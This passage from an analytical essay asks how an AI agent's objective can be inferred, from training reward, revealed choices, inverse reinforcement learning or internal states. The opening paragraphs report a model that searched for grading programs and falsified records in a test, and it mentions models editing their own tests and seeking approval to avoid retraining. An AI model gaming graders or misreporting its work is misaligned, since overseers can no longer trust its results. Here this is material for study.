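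Models' written reasoning is further evidence for this, but it doesn't establish their motive. In a study of the same o3 training run, OpenAI researchers Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) found that the model increasingly reasoned about how its work would be scored, even in tests where its reasoning did not get longer. In some tests, it also searched more often for a grading program. But they could not tell from the reasoning why it misbehaved. In a test that tempts the model to falsify records, later training cut reasoning about oversight from 54.9 to 2.7 per cent of cases and misbehaviour from 95.2 to 0.7 per cent. They don't yet know whether the model thought about oversight less or just wrote about it less.

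Højmark and colleagues' definition doesn't specify the motive either. A *terminal* reward-seeker wants the grader's approval for its own sake, while an *instrumental* one wants it as a means to something else, such as avoiding retraining. Both would side with the grader in these experiments. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds other possibilities, including a model that wants developers to deploy it, regardless of its reward. These motives could lead to very different behaviour when nobody is grading.

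Even a terminal reward-seeker would not quite fit the reward-based standard. The documents about coding style were false, and no training process had rewarded the models for following them. A model that follows them is pursuing what it believes a grader rewards now, which may differ from the reward it was trained on. Judged by its training reward, some of its choices would be mistakes, even if it did exactly what it was trying to do.

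### Four meanings of "the objective of training"

Much of the disagreement comes from using "the agent's objective" to mean several things. The table separates these meanings for the CoinRun agent and for a coding model that has learned to edit its tests.

| Meaning | CoinRun agent | Coding model |
|---|---|---|
| The coded reward | 10 points for touching the coin | A reward when the tests pass |
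| The designer's intention | Get the coin, wherever it is | Write code that works |
| The goal that best explains success in training | Reaching the coin or reaching the right-hand end | Making the tests pass |
| What the agent now pursues | Moving right | Perhaps editing tests, or perhaps pleasing a grader |

The coded reward is the easiest to identify, and it can never be cyclic. But it may not cover new options, and it may not exist if developers train directly on comparisons that no single score can represent. The designer's intention covers more cases, but only as far as the designer has thought about them. If the designer is a group that decides by majority, the intention can be cyclic.

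Often, no single goal best explains an agent's success in training. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, a forum essay, points out that a desire for reward, a collection of habits suited to particular situations, and an almost arbitrary long-term goal could all produce high-scoring behaviour. If these lead to the same actions in training, researchers can't tell from training records which one the agent has. They have to test the agent in new situations where the candidates would lead to different actions, such as a level with the coin in the middle.

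Developers have good reason to judge an agent by their own intention, since they built it for a purpose. If a maze agent goes round the cross on its way to a ring, they can call this a fault and retrain it without supposing that the agent was aiming at the cross, just as they would fix a thermostat that kept a room too cold. Saying that the agent made a mistake in pursuing its own objective is a stronger claim, and it requires evidence that the agent is pursuing the reward. The evidence is against this for the CoinRun agent. There is some evidence that the late o3 model was pursuing a grader's approval, at least on coding tasks like those it had trained on.

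## Can the agent's objective be read from its choices?

The CoinRun agent ran to the right end of the level and generally ignored the coin it had been rewarded for reaching. Under the *revealed-preference standard*, an agent's objective is whatever best describes its choices. By that standard, this agent's objective is to reach the end, or just to keep moving right, and missing the coin is not a mistake.

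The idea of reading preferences from choices comes from economics. As Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues explain in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), it promises to show what people prefer, and even to measure how much they prefer it. It has further advantages for AI agents. It aims to predict behaviour, which is often what we most want to do. It needs only the model's choices, so it works even when the developer keeps the training secret. It also assumes nothing about whether the agent feels anything.

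Consistent choices do not by themselves reveal an agent's objective. According to Afriat's theorem, a result about consumers, some utility function accounts for a finite record of purchases at different prices exactly when the record contains no cycles of a certain kind. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) uses this theorem to design a penalty for incoherence in language models. The penalty is zero whenever some utility function fits the model's behaviour, so a model that consistently tried to harm people could avoid it as easily as one that consistently tried to help them. The paper therefore proposes using the penalty alongside other training signals.

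### Desires as the best explanation of behaviour

An economist can treat revealed preferences as a convenient summary of behaviour. *Interpretationism*, a view in the philosophy of mind, makes the stronger claim that a system has beliefs and desires if it behaves in complex ways that beliefs and desires best explain, whatever is going on inside it. Its best-known defenders are Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) explains that, on this view, a system's desires are the goals its actions promote, and its beliefs are what would have to be true for those actions to promote those goals.

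We therefore have to work out an agent's beliefs and desires together. The CoinRun agent might want to reach the end of the level, or it might want the coin and believe that the coin is always at the end. Both explanations fit its behaviour in training. The second is less plausible when the agent runs past a coin in plain view, because we would have to add that it doesn't recognise the coin or doesn't believe what it sees.

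Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, point out that interpretationism allows very simple creatures to have desires without being conscious. Even a maze agent could then have desires, but only if they are the best explanation of its behaviour, and "it steers towards red patches" may explain just as much.

Language models that act over many steps are better candidates. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) discusses Smallville, a simulated town where each character is run by a language model with a written memory. One character organised a Valentine's Day party by meeting every resident, inviting them and asking which activities they would like. A natural explanation is that the character wanted the party to go well. Goldstein and Levinstein make a similar point about coding agents, which break a task into parts, write a plan, test the code and try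 something else when the plan fails.

They also see three difficulties with coding agents. A coding agent gets its goal from the user's prompt. It usually starts each session with no memory of the last one. Its behaviour also reflects its original training text, its later training, the developer's instructions and the user's, without a clear order of priority among them.

Goldstein and Levinstein consider instability potentially the most serious threat to the idea that language models have desires. If a small change in wording makes a model behave very differently, it is hard to see its actions as means to a single goal. They suggest in reply that each conversation might produce a separate agent, so that one wants to win at chess and another wants to write a good poem, or that a single goal, such as pleasing the user, might explain all the different behaviour. These two replies attribute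 different desires to the same model, and they call for more research on how stable models' behaviour is.

### Inferring a reward from behaviour

Reinforcement learning starts with a reward and produces a policy. *Inverse reinforcement learning* reverses this by inferring a reward that would explain a policy or a record of what an agent did. Researchers developed it mainly to infer people's preferences from their behavior, but the same mathematics applies to a trained network.

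The method needs a *behavioural model*, which is an assumption about how the agent turns a reward into behaviour. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) defines it as a function that assigns a policy to each possible reward. If the function assigns the same policy to two rewards, we can't tell them apart with any amount of data about that policy.

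Some of this ambiguity is harmless. For example, doubling every reward changes neither the best policy nor the ranking of outcomes. Other ambiguity comes from observing the agent in too few situations. If training leaves it unclear whether a maze agent wants crosses or red things, testing it in a maze with a blue cross and a red ring will help settle the question.

A common behavioural model is Boltzmann-rational choice, the rule behind Bradley-Terry scores. Written with the expected utility U(c) of each option c, it is:

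P(c) ∝ e^(βU(c))

Here β measures how reliably the agent chooses what it prefers. When β is 0, the agent chooses at random, and when β is large, it almost always takes the best option. Suppose an agent picks the ring over the diamond 70 per cent of the time. Under the model, β times the difference in utility is then about 0.85. The agent might have a β of 1 and a utility difference of 0.85, or a β of 10 and a difference of 0.085. If we allow β to be negative, the agent might prefer the diamond and tend to choose what it likes less.

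An observer with a wrong behavioural model can also be confident in a wrong answer. Suppose an agent multiplies a reward by 0.95 for each step of delay, as in the maze training, and can go to an object 5 steps away or one 10 steps away. The agent values the farther object 1.2 times as much as the nearer one, but the extra delay reduces this to 0.93 times, so it goes to the nearer one. An observer who assumes that the agent doesn't mind waiting will conclude that it values the nearer object more.

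Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out how far an agent's behaviour can depart from each standard behavioural model before the inferred reward becomes misleading. People often depart from these models, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues stress that people's errors are systematic, so anyone who models every error as random noise will mistake some errors for preferences.

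### One policy, many goals

We cannot infer both an agent's reward and its errors from its behaviour alone, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*.

They describe an agent by a pair (p, R), where R is its reward and p is its *planner*, a rule that turns any reward into a policy. The planner contains all the agent's skill and biases. A pair fits a policy π if p(R) = π. Any reward can be paired with some planner to fit any policy, because a planner can ignore the reward and always output that policy. The table shows three pairs that fit any given policy.

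| Planner | Reward | What the agent is like |
|---|---|---|
| Always takes the action with the highest reward | 1 for each action the policy takes, 0 for any other | It pursues its goal perfectly |
| Always takes the action with the lowest reward | −1 for each action the policy takes, 0 for any other | It has the opposite goal and fails at it every time |
| Follows the policy whatever the reward | 0 for everything | It has no goal |

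The perfect maximiser in the first row resembles Shah's twitching agent, whose utility function rewards exactly what it does. The trick in the second row also works for sensible explanations. An agent that pursues R with certain biases behaves exactly like one that pursues −R with a planner that reverses every reward before applying the same biases. For example, a chess player who wants to win but sometimes blunders would play the same moves as one who wants to lose but whose planner reverses that goal and makes the same blunders.

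Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the agent's whole policy and can predict every action, so more observation would not help. But if the observer tries to act on the agent's behalf without assumptions about the planner, then whatever the observer does, the agent might have a reward under which the loss is at least half the worst possible loss.

Choosing the simplest explanation does not guarantee choosing the right one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner-reward pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any program that produces a pair that fits the agent's choices can, with a little extra code, apply the planner to the reward and so produce the policy. A little more code turns the policy into any of the three pairs in the table. Those three pairs are therefore always nearly as simple as the simplest possible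 explanation.

A sensible explanation of a person's choices is probably much longer, because it has to specify the size of every bias. For example, irrelevant numbers affect how much people bid for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. An explanation that separates people's wants from their errors has to specify how much of each bid is error.

This last step is a conjecture about people, supported by informal arguments. For a maze agent, a sensible explanation might be almost as short as the policy. Even then, it would only be about as short as the three pairs in the table and its own sign-reversed version, since reversing the signs takes very little code. The whole argument also assumes a reasonable programming language, because one could invent a language in which any chosen explanation is short.

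### What narrows the field

People judge one another's goals and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share *normative assumptions*, which are beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Nobody could have learned these from observed behaviour alone. One natural assumption is that agents usually achieve their goals better than they would by acting at random, which rules out the interpretation that a chess player who keeps winning wants to lose.

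Interpretationism includes such an assumption in its definition of desire. If an agent's desires are the goals its actions promote, it cannot desire one thing and perfectly promote the opposite. A critic who objects that this settles the question by definition has to explain what it would mean for the chess player to want to lose if nothing it ever does serves that end.

People only partly share the assumptions they use to interpret behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann cite studies in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour differently. They also cite studies in which people disagreed about which gamble it was rational to choose, and sometimes changed their minds after hearing an argument. Observers with different assumptions could therefore infer different objectives from the same agent's choices.

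Varied tests can rule out some objectives if we assume the agent is competent. For the CoinRun agent, moving the coin is enough to show that it isn't pursuing the coin. New tests also give us a reason to prefer explanations that predict behaviour, such as "it prefers crosses", over "it follows its policy", which predicts nothing about a new maze until we run the agent there. Armstrong and Mindermann's proof removes this advantage because it assumes the observer already knows the whole policy.

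No test of a trained agent can separate a maximiser of R from a minimiser of −R, because they act alike everywhere. They would act differently only if given a different reward function. We can't do that with a person, but we can train another network on a new reward function. Brown and Young did this with 298 maze agents, which generally came to favour the colours and shapes of the goals they had been rewarded for reaching. So training an agent and then letting it act works roughly like a planner that maximises its reward function, not one that minimises it. This is good evidence against interpreting the agent as a minimiser of −R, but it comes from the training process, and the revealed-preference standard was supposed to work without such evidence.

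### Reading objectives from the course of training

Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin (2026), in *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives*, explicitly use the training process. Developers often train language models on scores from a reward model, but a single score doesn't show which qualities earned it. Their method, Obj-Disco, tries to express the reward as a weighted combination of a few objectives in plain English, such as "increase response length".

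It needs the reward signal and a series of *checkpoints*, which are copies of the model saved during training. It then repeats four steps:

1. Find the prompts on which the objectives found so far explain the reward worst.
2. Show another language model how the answers to those prompts changed from checkpoint to checkpoint, and ask it to propose objectives that describe the change.
3. Keep the proposal that most reduces the unexplained part of the reward.
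4. Check that several language models can score answers for this objective from its description alone, and that the scores follow a smooth trend over training. If not, discard it.

Chen and colleagues tested the discovered objectives by training a fresh model on them and measuring how much of the original reward it earned. They used two language models (Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B) and two training algorithms. In some trials they had built the original reward themselves from three known objectives, and in others they used publicly available reward models. The fresh model consistently earned more than 90 per cent of the reward that the originally trained model earned, which neither of two simpler methods achieved.

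That figure is less decisive than it looks because the measure doesn't subtract the reward an untrained model would earn. If an untrained model averaged 0.6 and the trained one 0.8, a method that discovered nothing would still score 75 per cent. Two models can also earn similar rewards while behaving differently.

Chen and colleagues therefore asked people to compare the models' behaviour by picking which of four answers was most similar to one from the originally trained model.

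| Source of the answer | How often people picked it |
|---|---|
| Model trained on Obj-Disco's objectives | 35.6% |
| Model trained on objectives proposed from one random sample | 27.1% |
| Model without this training | 20.6% |
| Model trained on objectives proposed in batches and filtered | 16.7% |

Obj-Disco did best, but people preferred another answer almost two thirds of the time. Picking at random would give each option 25 per cent. In a second study, participants saw example answers chosen to illustrate an objective and had to identify that objective from a list of four. They succeeded 39.9 per cent of the time, against 25.5 per cent with randomly chosen examples.

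Obj-Disco's most useful result was on a reward model meant to encourage helpfulness. It found that the model rewarded more specific advice, longer answers, and being more permissive "in discussing illegal or unethical acts". Obj-Disco reported an undesirable objective of this kind 20 times in 34 trials, compared with 7 times for the filtering method and never for the single random sample. Choosing from a list of 15 objectives written in advance identified one 15 times, which is not clearly worse, but this method requires people to think of the objectives first.

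Obj-Disco describes what the reward encouraged and how the model changed in response. It would not show whether the CoinRun agent's objective is to touch the coin or to reach the right-hand end, because both explain the reward equally well in training. Because Obj-Disco explains a score, its objectives combine into a ranking of answers even if the trained model's own choices form a cycle.

### Both standards applied to one agent

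The small dial shows how far the standards can diverge. Suppose a developer trains an agent to choose settings, using the net value, n − n²/10, as the reward. When two settings differ in pain by 3 units or less, the trained agent ignores that difference and takes the one with more money. If it moves up one setting at a time, it stops at 15.

By the reward-based standard, the agent's objective is setting 5, where the reward peaks at 2.5, and each of the ten steps from 5 to 15 is a mistake. The first step lowers the reward by 0.1 and the last by 1.9, for a total loss of 10.

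Under the revealed-preference standard, the answer depends on which choices we count. When offered pairs of settings, the agent chooses 10 over 9, 11 over 10, and 9 over 11, so no ranking fits all its choices. We could instead use the ranking with the fewest exceptions. Settings 0 to 15 form 120 pairs, and the agent has a definite preference in 116 of them. The best ranking matches 110 of these preferences and puts setting 7 first. Ranking the settings by training reward matches 103.

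The agent's dial movements fit a utility function that its direct choices contradict. It turns the dial up at every setting below 15 and stays at 15, exactly as if its utility were highest at 15 and fell with distance from it. But given a direct choice, it would take any setting from 0 to 13 over 15.

| Evidence | Objective | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Training reward | Setting 5 | All ten steps from 5 to 15 |
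| Pairwise choices, fitted exactly | None | None can be identified |
| Pairwise choices, fitted as well as possible | Setting 7 | 6 of 116 choices |
| Where it stops on the dial | Setting 15 | None |

For an interpretationist, who doesn't have to choose a row, the best explanation is that the agent wants money and dislikes pain, weighs them equally, and overlooks small differences in pain. This accounts for every choice in the example, including the cycles. It also gives the agent the same objective as the training reward, without using any information about training.

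If this explanation is right, the agent should also stop at 5 once we improve its perception so that it notices any difference in pain above 1 unit. An agent that wanted setting 15 would carry on as before. If the improved agent did stop at 5, that would be good evidence that it had been making a mistake by its own standard. The self-torturer's critics can't run this test on him because they can't make his senses finer.

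### Looking inside the agent

Some philosophers think behaviour can't settle what an agent wants, even in principle. *Representationalists*, such as Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske, hold that a system has a desire only if it contains an internal state that represents what it wants and plays the right part in producing its actions.

Two dial agents could make exactly the same choices through different computations. The first accurately computes the net value of each setting, but a later stage discards small differences in pain. The second compares money and pain directly and never computes a net value. A representationalist could say that the first agent aims for the best net value and fails to reach it, while the second has no such goal. An interpretationist has to treat them alike, at least until a change to the networks makes them behave differently.

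Goldstein and Levinstein think representationalists will find the question about language models easier to answer, because researchers can inspect everything inside a network. One of their examples is a model trained only on move lists from the board game Othello. Probes trained on its internal activity classified each square as black, white or empty with an error rate of 1.7 per cent, which is good evidence that the model represents the board. But such a representation is closer to a belief than to a desire, and even to count as a belief it has to guide what the system does.

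Mazeika and colleagues' probes, which predicted language models' utilities, come closer to finding desires, but they do not show whether the models use that information when they choose. Different parts of a network may also encode different goals. In CoinRun, the actor had apparently learned to move right while the critic assigned high value to being at the wall, and a theory that infers goals from internal states needs a reason to treat one of these as the agent's goal. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, find technical and conceptual problems with inferring goals from either internal states or behaviour.

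### Prediction, fault and satisfaction

For prediction, the agent's choices are the best starting point. Someone predicting from the training reward would wrongly expect the dial agent to stop at 5. The most accurate description of this agent is its whole rule of choice, including the threshold for noticing pain, and no utility function over settings can replace that rule. Armstrong and Mindermann's result does not prevent prediction, because all the pairs that fit a policy imply the same actions. Training records are useful when nobody has yet observed the agent in the relevant situations, as when Brown and Young predicted maze agents' preferences from their training goals alone.

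To fault an agent's choices, we need a standard they can fail to meet. If we revise the objective until it fits everything the agent does, none of its choices can count as a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann remark, about economists' use of revealed preferences, that failing to achieve something achievable doesn't mean one wanted to fail. A developer can still call the dial agent's move from 5 to 15 a fault in the product. To show that the agent fails by its own standard, we need other evidence, such as a change in its choices when its perception improves.

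If AI systems can be better or worse off, it matters what would satisfy them. Goldstein and Levinstein mention an account on which harming someone means frustrating their desires, though they add that a being may also need to be conscious to be harmed. The training reward is a poor guide to what would satisfy an agent unless the agent has come to want what was rewarded. For example, giving the CoinRun agent the coin it was rewarded for reaching would not satisfy any desire it has shown.

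Where an agent ends up is an equally poor guide. The dial agent ends up at 15, but it prefers 14 of the 15 lower settings. No setting is one that it prefers to all others. But settings 4, 5, 6 and 7 each lose to only two others in direct comparisons, and their rewards, between 2.1 and 2.5, are close to the maximum. Someone who wanted to treat this agent well could choose any of these four without first deciding what its objective is.

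With a language model, we may first need to decide whose desires we are trying to identify. If each conversation produces a separate agent, satisfying one does nothing for the next, and a preference that reverses between conversations is a disagreement between two agents. If the same agent persists across conversations, the reversal is an inconsistency in what it wants, and we would have to find out which answer, if either, reflects a stable desire.
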